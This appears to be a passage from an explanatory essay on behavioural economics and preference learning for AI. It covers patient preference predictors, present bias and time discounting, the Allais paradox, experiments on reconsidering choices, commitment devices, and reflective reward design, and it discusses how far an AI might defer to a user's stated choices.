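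The happier of two possible future selves also does not necessarily have the better preferences. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a wine connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a beginner does, yet few connoisseurs would want to lose their refined taste to enjoy cheap wine again.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what their new life would be like and who they would become. For Ana, this means asking whether she minds becoming someone who needs her sister less. An AI can tell her that this often happens to people who move away. But her answer will be a preference about what kind of person to be, and a better forecast of her happiness won't give her that preference.

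### Predicting what a patient would want

These questions become urgent when doctors must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. An advance directive, in which people record their wishes beforehand, can help, but most people never write one, and it may not cover the situation. Doctors then usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, say that even in research conditions, relatives predict the patient's choice only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

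Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, background and other characteristics. Critics replied that decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values. Earp and colleagues therefore suggested a personalized version, a language model further trained on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.

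A simpler machine-learning prototype by Georg Starke and colleagues has been up to 70.6 percent accurate. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The paper also describes a system that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then predicted their survey answers about 85 percent as well as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

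It is hard to decide what such a tool should predict. Suppose Tom once wrote that he would rather die than live with a colostomy, and now only an operation that leaves him with one can save his life. In a study by Ubel and colleagues, around one person in ten preferred death to either a colostomy or a wound infection that took a year to heal. A tool that reproduced Tom's stated preference would predict that he would refuse the operation.

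If Tom wrote this because he expected to be miserable every day, he was probably wrong, and a tool that corrected his forecast might predict that he would accept. If he wrote it because he could not bear the loss of privacy, learning about other patients' moods might not have changed his mind. Since the sentence in his email is the same in both cases, the tool would need evidence of his reasons, and any correction made without it would be a guess about whether he should live or die.

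Earp and colleagues partly address this. Responding to the philosopher Ben Schwan, they say that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen another. For example, a fear of needles that stopped a patient from agreeing to an injection should not count as a reason to withhold it. They don't say whether a mistaken forecast should count, but their argument seems to apply to forecasts at least as well, since Tom might disown a factual error more readily than a fear.

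However, the usual test of these tools favours reproducing errors. Researchers describe imaginary illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves and check whether the tool predicts their answers. Those answers reflect the mistaken forecasts that healthy people make, so a tool that corrected the forecasts would disagree with more of the answers and score lower. A tool that scores well may therefore be copying healthy people's mistakes.

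A better test would compare predictions with what people choose after learning how patients feel. Even this test would miss the changes in preferences that come with illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. The paper distinguishes predicting a person's preferences about a future illness from predicting the preferences of the person they will become. Substituted judgement is normally based on the earlier person's preferences, so Tom's present weights would still count even if he would later have come to value life with a colostomy.

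Much of this difficulty disappears if someone asks Tom in time. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal in which the predictor drafts an advance directive, and people check and edit it while they are well. If the draft said that Tom would refuse a colostomy, the predictor could show him how people with colostomies describe their days and ask whether he still agreed. He could also write down his reasons, so that his doctors would know whether later evidence about patients' moods should matter.

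## Is giving less weight to the future a bias?

Each payday, Ana puts off saving for old age until next month. Some possible reasons for the delay are errors, while others may be part of what she values.

### Four reasons to take the money now

Suppose someone offers Ana $100 today or $110 in a year, and she takes the $100. At least four things could make the later sum worth less than $100 to her.

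| Her reason | What the $110 is worth to her today |
|---|---|
| Risk: she sees a 15 percent chance that the money will never arrive | 110 × 0.85 = $93.50 |
| Expected wealth: she will be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter 20 percent less | 110 × 0.8 = $88 |
| Pure time preference: she gives anything a year away 90 percent of its weight | 110 × 0.9 = $99 |
| Present bias: she gives anything that is not immediate 70 percent of its weight | 110 × 0.7 = $77 |

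Someone who saw only this choice could not tell her reason, but further questions would help. If she would wait once a bank guaranteed the payment, risk was probably the reason. To test for present bias, economists move both payments further into the future and see whether the choice changes.

### Why plans reverse

In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, each extra period of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same proportion. If u(x₀) is the utility of what happens now, u(x₁) the utility of what happens next period, and so on, the whole sequence is worth:

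u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …

With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95, a benefit one year away has 95 percent of its full weight, and a benefit two years away has about 90 percent. A steady 5 percent chance each year of losing the benefit would produce the same weights, so δ measures pure time preference only after we account for risk.

Exponential discounting never makes people reverse a plan. Suppose someone with discount factor δ chooses between $100 at time t and $110 one period later, and each dollar gives one unit of utility. The options are worth 100δᵗ and 110δᵗ⁺¹. Dividing both by δᵗ leaves 100 and 110δ, so the person's preference is the same whether t is today or ten years from now.

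The quasi-hyperbolic model adds a second number, β, which reduces the weight of everything except the present:

u(x₀) + β × [δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …]

This is ordinary exponential discounting if β is 1, but if β is below 1, the person is present-biased. Suppose Ana's β is 0.7, each period is a month, and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. If she can have $100 now or $110 next month, the $110 counts as $77, so she takes the $100. But if she can have $100 in one month or $110 in two, they count as $70 and $77, so she plans to wait for the $110. A month later, the $100 is available immediately, and she takes it instead.

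The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, discusses decisions in which a person's preferences at the time of action differ from the ones they had beforehand. His examples include smoking, scratching, procrastinating, staying awake and diving off a high board.

Distrust can produce the same choices as present bias. If Ana thinks that any promise of later payment has a 30 percent chance of failing, she will also value the $110 at $77 today and reverse her choice when both payments are in the future. Experimenters therefore have to convince participants that they will be paid.

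### Measuring present bias

Many early experiments asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates. One problem with this method is that people may not trust that the later payment will arrive. Another is that they can save and borrow, so they need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who can earn 12 percent a year elsewhere should take $100 now over $110 in a year, however patient they are.

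Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by asking people to schedule tedious work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study with a $100 bonus for finishing. The work was copying rows of blurry Greek letters and playing short games of Tetris, and each task took just under a minute.

In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. They did this at several exchange rates, so doing one task early might save them half a task later, or one and a half. In the second week, with the first batch of work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then picked one decision from either week, and participants had to do the work it specified.

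The 80 people in the main analysis initially assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When that date came, they assigned it only 24.1, about 9 percent fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.888, meaning that work a week away carried about 11 percent less weight than the same work today. They found almost no further discounting over the week.

To rule out projection bias, the researchers had participants do ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so that no one chose while fresh on one occasion and tired on another.

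The same people showed much less present bias when dividing cash between dates, with an estimated β of 0.974. The researchers classed 56 percent of them as present-biased about work but only 33 percent about money, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated. An AI that watched how someone handled small payments would therefore learn little about how they put off work. Another 29 percent showed the opposite bias about work, choosing to do more when the day arrived than they had planned, so correcting everyone for the average bias would make some people's results worse.

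*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method, in which people divide work or money between dates. The average was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

Researchers may be more willing to report results that show present bias, and Imai and colleagues found modest signs of this. After correcting for it, they estimated β for effort at 0.90 to 0.93, though one of their three correction methods raised it to 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Only nine studies measured effort, so the average could still change.

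Other research suggests that these estimates may understate or overstate present bias. In most such experiments, each decision has only a small chance of being carried out. Reddinger (2025) had workers schedule thirty to fifty minutes of tasks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of their choice was certain as well as immediate. But Matthew Gibson showed people information about their past choices and found that present bias could not be the only cause of their reversals. The results were consistent with optimism, a mistaken belief about the future.

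A β of 0.7 therefore implies a stronger present bias than is usual in these experiments. At 0.9, the $110 next month counts as $99, so Ana still narrowly prefers the $100 today. At 0.95, it counts as $104.50, so she waits.

### Impatience in 61 countries

People everywhere discount the future to some extent, but their circumstances affect how much. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices about money. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the researchers raised the later sum to $600 and then to $750. In other countries, the amounts were similar as a share of a typical local income.

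Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person from 0 for the most patient pattern of answers to 19 for the least patient. Country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but people within a country differed from one another much more than countries did. The researchers also looked for five inconsistencies, including present bias, and found at least one in 54 percent of people.

Very high inflation was strongly associated with preferring money now. That preference is sensible where prices rise quickly, because a sum 10 percent larger may buy less in a year. Yet people in countries with higher inflation were less likely to show present bias. Someone who always chooses the earlier payment, whether it is due now or later, is impatient but never reverses a plan. An AI that treated impatience as a sign of present bias would misjudge many people living through a financial crisis.

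### When the arithmetic is hard

Exponential discounting applies the same yearly rate to short and long delays. In experiments with money, the rate implied by people's choices usually falls steeply as the delay gets longer. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic, and many have attributed it to present bias or similar preferences. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether difficulty with the calculation could explain it instead.

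The experiment gave 500 people two sets of problems. In one, people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months. In the other, they valued immediate payments described in an awkward way, such as $50 shrunk by 4 percent twelve times, which is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31. Nobody had to wait for the payments in the second set, so impatience could not affect those answers.

People's choices followed the same pattern anyway. They valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. In the problems with real delays, the implied yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the problems without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra rounds, which is 86 percent as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the problems without delays, they got a β of 0.85, which an economist would normally take as strong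 evidence of present bias. Here it came entirely from miscalculation.

In further experiments on delayed payments, the researchers asked people how sure they were of their answers and gave them some problems twice. Those who were sure discounted at a nearly constant rate. The hyperbolic pattern was stronger among people who answered the same problem inconsistently, and when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as long algebraic expressions.

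Some present bias remained. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months further away, the implied yearly rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the equivalent change in the problems without delays had the opposite effect. So miscalculation explains most of the decline in impatience as delays grow, but not why people treat immediate payments differently. These experiments used money and food vouchers, and people may find it easier to judge how much work they want to do today.

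Miscalculation also makes it hard to measure pure time preference. The researchers chose the 4 percent in the shrinking problems to match the monthly discount they had estimated from real delays. If Ana applied that discount for fifty years, a billion dollars at seventy-five would be worth about two cents to her today. Few people would agree that they care so little about their old age. So an AI should not take a discount rate from small choices about money and apply it to a pension.

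### Which parts are mistakes?

Risk and expected wealth are good reasons for Ana to save less if her beliefs about them are true. If she thinks her pension fund has a one in three chance of collapsing and the real chance is one in a hundred, an AI should tell her. It should also tell her if she expects a pay rise that she will not get.

Poor arithmetic is also a mistake by Ana's own standards. If $100 grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $1,150 in fifty years. Someone who forgets that the interest also earns interest will expect $350. The AI can correct this without deciding how much Ana should care about the future. People often seem to welcome this kind of help. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

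Ana may also be wrong about what she will do. If on each of the past twenty paydays she has resolved to start saving next month, she has good evidence that she won't, and an AI could point this out. But she might know all of this and still spend the money. Her choice would then depend on how she weighs the present against her later life.

### Why Ana puts off saving

Suppose Ana is 25 and discounts future outcomes with a yearly δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.7. Saving $100 this month costs her 100 units of enjoyment. By the time she is 75, the money will have grown to about $1,150. She expects to have less to live on by then, so each dollar will do her about 30 percent more good, and the savings will be worth about 1,500 units.

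With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 8 percent of its weight (0.95⁵⁰). That reduces the 1,500 units to about 115, and present bias reduces them further, to 81.

| How Ana weighs saving $100 | Cost | Benefit at 75 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| This month, with present bias | 100 | 81 | Spends |
| Next month, as she sees it today | 70 | 81 | Plans to save |
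| This month, with β set to 1 | 100 | 115 | Saves |
| This month, with β and δ both set to 1 | 100 | 1,500 | Saves far more than $100 |

The first two rows show why she keeps resolving to start next month. The cost of saving next month is not immediate, so present bias shrinks both the cost and the benefit. When next month comes, the cost is immediate and counts as 100 again.

She already wants to save from next month onwards, and setting β to 1 makes her start now. But she still gives her life at seventy-five only 8 percent of the weight she gives to today.

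### Should the planning self decide?

Economists often judge present-biased choices by the long-run view. They ask what the person would choose if none of the consequences were immediate, which means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. By this standard, Ana's plan to save is right and her spending on payday is a mistake.

The best argument for the long-run view is that Ana does better by it even on payday. Seen from today, saving $100 this month is worth 81 − 100, or −19. Saving on any later payday is worth 81 − 70, or +11. Over the next twelve paydays, she has three plans to consider:

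| Plan | Value to Ana today |
|---|---|
| Start next month | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| Start now and continue | 121 − 19 = 102 |
| Never start | 0 |

Ana would most like to start next month, but she cannot rely on doing so, because next month she will face the same figures and put it off again. Her choice is therefore between starting now and never starting, and she prefers to start now. The same is true on every later payday. Even on the twelfth, she would be glad to have eleven months of savings, and would prefer a year of saving to a year without it. The long-run view therefore does not have to favour Ana on one payday at the expense of Ana on another, since she would accept the same rule on all of them.

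This argument depends on the choice recurring, so it helps less with a single decision, such as whether to dive off a high board. A swimmer may resolve on the ground to dive and then refuse at the top, and the refusal need not affect any later dives. We would then need another reason to favor the original plan.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer find it odd for a planner to protect the interests of former selves who no longer exist. Ana made her resolution last month, and the Ana who must now give up the money disagrees with it. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) complains more broadly that when people's choices conflict, economists have tended to pick a standard to suit each model and defend it with "loose and inevitably controversial intuition".

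The usual vocabulary can settle the question in advance. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, distinguishes a rule-oriented self from an impulsive self. He avoids calling the first rational and long-run and the second irrational and short-run, because this would bias the discussion towards the long-run self. Read (2006), in *Which side are you on?*, likewise treats self-command as a question of ethics.

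We also have practical reasons to doubt the planning self. People who plan from a distance may underestimate how hard the plan will be on them. Someone who has just eaten, for example, may plan a diet that is too strict, and the swimmer on the ground may not have understood how high the board was. Some people plan to work every weekend and are better off when they give in and see their friends.

A plan can also reflect guilt more than what is good for the person. Bernheim describes someone who always chooses the most virtuous option because they would feel too guilty choosing anything else. Their choices show what they consider virtuous, but not what would make them happiest. If Ana resolves to save only because her parents taught her that spending is shameful, her resolution is weak evidence that saving is good for her.

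Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that gives equal weight to choices made in advance and choices made in the moment. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose Ana, whose β is 0.7, must choose between $100 and a larger sum a month later. If the $100 is immediate, she will wait for anything above about $143, since 143 × 0.7 is just over 100. If both payments are in the future, she will wait for anything above $100. By this standard, waiting for $150 is better, because she would do so in both cases. The standard leaves open whether waiting for $110 is better, because she would do so only when both payments are in the future.

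This standard never overrules a person's choice, but it doesn't settle whether Ana should save, because she plans to save and then spends. An AI that went further would need a reason to prefer one of her choices. The series of paydays is one such reason, and it would be stronger if Ana said her spending was a lapse. If she said her resolutions were only what she felt she ought to want, the AI would have less reason to enforce them.

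### Is pure time preference irrational?

The long-run view leaves Ana's δ of 0.95 in place. Several philosophers think this discounting is also a mistake. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. A smaller good now may be preferable because it is more certain, but not simply because it comes sooner.

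Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, took a similar view in 1928 when he calculated how much a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, and thought people discount them only because their imagination is weak. But in a talk three years earlier he had admitted to feeling differently. He said the world would one day cool and everything would die, but this was so far off that its present value at compound discount was almost nothing.

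If Ramsey was right about imagination, pure time preference comes partly from failing to grasp the facts, and a vivid enough picture of old age might remove it. Brandt's therapy could in principle test this. If Ana spent a month with her grandmother, understood what it was like to be old and poor, and still gave her own old age 8 percent of its weight, weak imagination would no longer convincingly explain her preference.

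In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to show that a pattern of concern can be irrational even when it involves no false belief. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much and that he will be the one to feel it. Most people think something is wrong with this preference, and the only fault seems to be that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain.

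Meghan Sullivan makes a similar argument against discounting in *Time Biases* (2018). She holds that a rational person's preferences about their own life should not depend on arbitrary differences, and that distance in time is arbitrary.

Defenders of pure time preference can accept that the man with the Tuesdays is strange but deny that Ana is like him, because at 75 she will have different friends and projects and will remember little of this year. Parfit thought that someone could reasonably care less about their distant future because they will have fewer psychological connections to it. But these connections do not weaken by a steady 5 percent a year. Ana may change a great deal between 25 and 40 and very little between 74 and 75, so this argument would support a different pattern of weights, and no discount at all for a person who hardly changed.

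Hume's view offers a more thorough defence. It holds that a person can be well informed, reason correctly and still pursue any goal, so Ana need not be making a mistake when she cares less about her old age. Anyone who accepts this must say the same about the man with the Tuesdays. Many philosophers find that unacceptable, while others are willing to call his preference bizarre but not irrational.

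Ana can't settle the matter by imagining what she will think at seventy-five, because her older self is no more neutral than her present one. She would very probably wish that she had saved more. But what she gave up to save will by then be in the past, and she may not care about it at all. If so, she would wish that she had saved more however much she had saved.

Her plans also don't give an AI the kind of evidence that it had against her present bias. With β at 1, she gives her old age the same low weight whenever she thinks about it, rather than resolving to give it full weight from next month and then failing to do so. Exponential discounting never makes her reverse a plan. To set δ to 1, the AI would have to rely on the philosophical argument that she ought to care equally about every part of her life, or on evidence that she wishes she did.

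Setting δ to 1 would also be a far larger change than setting β to 1. Setting β to 1 raises the weight of Ana's savings at 75 from about 5 percent to 8 percent. Setting δ to 1 as well raises it to 100 percent, which is thirteen times as much. Suppose her savings earn 5 percent a year and a 1 percent rise in spending is worth the same to her however much she spends. With δ at 0.95, she should then aim to spend about 0.9 times as much at 75 as at 25. With δ at 1, the figure is about 11.5 times.

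Few people would recognize a youth of poverty followed by a rich old age as what they had wanted all along. Ramsey noticed the same problem in his own calculation, which called for much more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Allowing for the chance of dying before seventy-five would reduce the figure, as would a lower return. With a 2 percent return, Ana should still aim to spend 2.7 times as much. This doesn't prove that pure time preference is rational, since the assumption about spending could also be wrong. But an AI that moved Ana's money because of this argument would be taking a great risk with her life.

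### Other people's futures

Ana lives with the consequences herself when she discounts her own old age, but when she discounts other people's futures, the consequences fall on people who have not agreed to them. She may be treating those people unfairly even if Hume's defence shows that she is not irrational.

The results of discounting quickly become hard to accept. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, one death today outweighs twelve deaths in fifty years, or 28,000 in two hundred years. Sidgwick and Ramsey rejected this kind of discounting. A person could agree with them about future generations and still think that people are free to be imprudent with their own pensions.

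Risk and expected wealth can still justify some discounting. People in fifty years may be richer, in which case an extra dollar will do them less good, though their lives will not be worth less. Humanity may also die out. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed for that possibility in his 2006 review of climate change by discounting future welfare by 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, the welfare of people living in fifty years counts 95 percent as much as present welfare, compared with 8 percent at Ana's rate.

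An AI should therefore not infer one discount rate from Ana's behaviour and apply that rate to everything she asks it to do. If she asked it to divide a donation between feeding people this year and building a flood barrier that would save lives in fifty years, her failure to save for retirement would be a poor guide to how much she thinks those future lives should count.

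## What do people choose once they know about the bias?

Researchers can learn what people would want if they were better informed by informing them and seeing what they choose. They have done this with people who make inconsistent choices, give unevenly or break their own plans. These experiments are the most direct evidence available, but most give people one new fact and a few minutes to think about it. That is far less than the repeated, vivid exposure that Brandt requires or the full knowledge that Railton's advisor has.

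### Savage and Allais

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave some problems to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who had developed a theory of rational choice, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. In a well-known version of the problem, you choose a gamble and then draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. The prize that ticket pays depends on which gamble you chose.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
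|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune. They also choose D over C, because D offers a much larger prize at nearly the same odds. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so someone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

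Savage thought it over, reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Both men fully understood the problem, so neither needed more information.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether ordinary people would side with Savage. They gave 29 people imaginary gambles of this kind. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

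Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that more recent experiments with real money gave the same result. In one of these, 60 of 147 people broke the principle at first, and 61 did so after reading the opposing argument. The total barely changed because 32 people switched to following the principle while 33 switched to breaking it. An AI that gave Ana only the case for multiplying might therefore learn more about how persuasive that case is than about what she wants.

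### Rules that people accepted first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by asking people about rules before showing them any gambles. They described six rules of consistent choice to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. One rule, which Erna broke when she left the last apple, was that adding an option you do not pick should make no difference. For each rule, participants could let the researchers apply it for them or decide for themselves. Between 82 and 90 percent of participants accepted each rule.

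Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Finally, each person saw every case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. One randomly drawn decision determined their pay, so any answer could cost them money.

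| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option you do not pick makes no difference | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| You make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| You prefer the gamble with better odds of a high prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
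| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble makes no difference | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that both gambles share makes no difference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining few percent of cases, people made some other combination of changes. They sided with the rule in about four out of five of the conflicts they resolved, but they left more than a third of all conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts, since people left 31 percent unresolved the first time a rule came up and 40 percent the last time, though this difference could be chance.

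Some people may have revised their choices out of obedience. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered six absurd rules, each the opposite of a real one, such as preferring C to A after preferring A to B and B to C. Only about 11 percent of people accepted them. But when one of these rules conflicted with their choices, people changed the choices to fit it 20 percent of the time. If people defer to absurd rules that often, the 47 percent figure probably overstates how many choices they saw as mistakes.

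The two experiments put different pressures on people. Slovic and Tversky's participants weighed their own choices between one particular pair of gambles against an argument from the researchers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw two of their own answers conflict, after saying that they wanted the rule to govern all such choices. The experiments also tested different rules. The last two rules in the table are the closest to the sure-thing principle, and people changed 34 and 55 percent of the choices that conflicted with them, compared with 78 percent for the rule about adding an option.

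In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people were reliably more likely to revise in favour of the real rule than its absurd opposite for only two of the six rules, the first two in the table. The comparison is weak for the rule about making the same choice each time, because only seven conflicts involved its opposite. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about adding an option on 451 new people and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects. They suspect that people often fail to see how they have broken the more complicated rules, even after an explanation.

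Ana's case is closer to the simple rules. If she believes every life counts equally, she can see immediately that her two offers do not fit that belief.

### When people can see reasons to break a rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules. Absurd alternatives can make ordinary rules look better, and the simple diagrams didn't show why anyone might want to break the rules. People also saw a message that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, which may have felt like a reprimand.

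They therefore ran a new version with 237 people at the University of Bonn, covering four rules and leaving out the absurd ones. Everyone reviewed all their choices, including people who had rejected a rule or never broken it. Participants could see what both gambles would pay for each number the computer might draw, and therefore what they might regret. In one pair, the first gamble had the same chance of paying €30 as the second and a better chance of paying at least €9. But for one range of numbers, the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. A person might choose the second gamble to avoid that disappointment.

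Herweg and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The other 30 percent were mistakes, meaning that the person ended up accepting the rule and changed their choices to fit it. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common for the rule about better odds, but intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for the other three rules.

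This doesn't show that most violations in ordinary life are intentional. The 70 percent leaves out people who accepted a rule and kept breaking it, and the researchers deliberately picked gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. Together, the two experiments suggest that what people decide when they reconsider depends heavily on what they see at the time. To find out whether Ana stands by her offers, an AI would have to show her reasons for and against keeping them.

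People also revise their choices when nobody mentions a rule. In a survey about retirement investments, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed people where they had answered differently to two versions of the same choice. On average, people revised their answers toward what standard theory recommends. Pressure to agree with a rule is less likely to explain this, though people may still have wanted to look consistent.

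Some people's second thoughts may deserve more weight than others'. Mongin (2019) proposes using earlier answers to identify rational people and then examining their considered judgements. He argues that a rule gains authority when these people endorse it. An online study of 500 people by Nielsen and Rehbeck allows a rough version of this comparison, because it tested whether people resist tempting but wrong answers. When people with below-average scores broke the rule about mixing gambles, they changed their choices 36 percent of the time and dropped the rule 17 percent of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. The test covers only one part of rationality, but the results give no sign that better reasoners favor this rule.

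The online study also shows that many people gave these answers with little thought. Those who changed their choices to fit the rule first clicked after about 28 seconds, and those who dropped the rule first clicked after about 41 seconds. Nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

### Learning about sympathy for one victim

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) asked people who had just earned $5 for a donation. Some read an appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of people facing hunger in Africa. Half of each group first learned that people tend to give more to a specific person in need than to a large number of people.

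| | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved gifts to Rokia and hardly affected gifts to the millions. Giving became more even only because people gave less to Rokia, which resembles the option Dai called dividing. However, nobody in this experiment saw both appeals or reconsidered a gift they had already made. The lesson may also have put people in a colder mood without leading them to judge how much Rokia should get.

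The main finding has not replicated. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and classes it as a failure. They found no evidence that people give more to an identified victim. Which of the two appeals people saw explained almost none of the variation in giving, with 0.3 percent as the upper end of their estimate. Majumder and colleagues also failed to replicate Kogut and Ritov's experiment with sick children.

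If people do not already favour the identified victim, a lesson about the bias has nothing to correct. The drop from $2.83 to $1.36 is therefore poor evidence of how people respond when they learn about a real bias. Even so, if an AI told Ana about scope neglect and she cut her $10 offer to $0.12, the AI could not conclude that she had misunderstood, because her offers would then be consistent.

### Choosing limits in advance

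People who know they are present-biased can restrict their own future choices, which economists call commitment. For example, Ana could ask her bank to move a tenth of her salary each payday into an account she cannot withdraw from until she retires. If she did, she would seem to favor her plan to save over her later wish to spend.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) offered people this kind of control over their phones in *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded how long they spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Some could also set daily time limits, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. They got no reward for using the limits, but the option reduced their average use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 percent. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

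Augenblick and colleagues also let the people who scheduled tedious work in their experiment make their early plan binding. When this was free, 59 percent chose it, and those who had shown more present bias were more likely to do so. But few would pay even 25 cents for it, so their support for the plan may have been weak.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022) casts more doubt on what choosing commitment shows. Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would cost them money if they did not exercise often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of them also took a contract that would cost them money if they exercised too often, and it is hard to see how the same person could need both. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people find these contracts hard to value and often choose them by mistake. Some may also have accepted because they felt they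 ought to say yes to a researcher.

Whether people accepted a contract had little to do with how present-biased they were. When the researchers made some members more aware of their own inconsistency, fewer of them wanted a contract. We would expect the opposite if commitment were the informed choice. One possible reason is that people who realize they will probably stay at home even with a contract expect to pay the penalty.

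So if Ana turned down a savings plan with a penalty, she might still want to save but not trust herself to avoid the penalty. If she accepted, the AI could check whether she understood the plan by also offering her one that penalized saving. The phone study is better evidence in one respect, because people lived with their limits for weeks and could change them.

### Instructions and intentions

An AI can also depart from what someone asks for without the person changing their mind. In *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?*, a study by Horter and others, people in some circumstances preferred a machine to act on the intent behind their words rather than on the literal request (cited in Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*).

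This supports giving Fred box B when he asks for box A, because he already intends to get the diamond. It gives much less support to moving Ana's money into a pension when she has asked to spend it. She may mean what she says, even if a better-informed Ana would have asked for something else. People who want a machine to understand them may still object if it changes what they meant.

### Reflection before the AI learns

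*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that has people reflect on their preferences before it uses those preferences. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples near three other characters, each with its own orchard. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any action would harm someone.

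Each person first commented on a few examples. A language model then suggested what they seemed to be basing their judgements on and what else they might consider, and the person replied. The dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Another language model used the whole conversation to predict how the person would judge new cases.

The predictions for the apple game were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. For the car dilemmas, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent in both studies, and even the better system was wrong about a third of the time.

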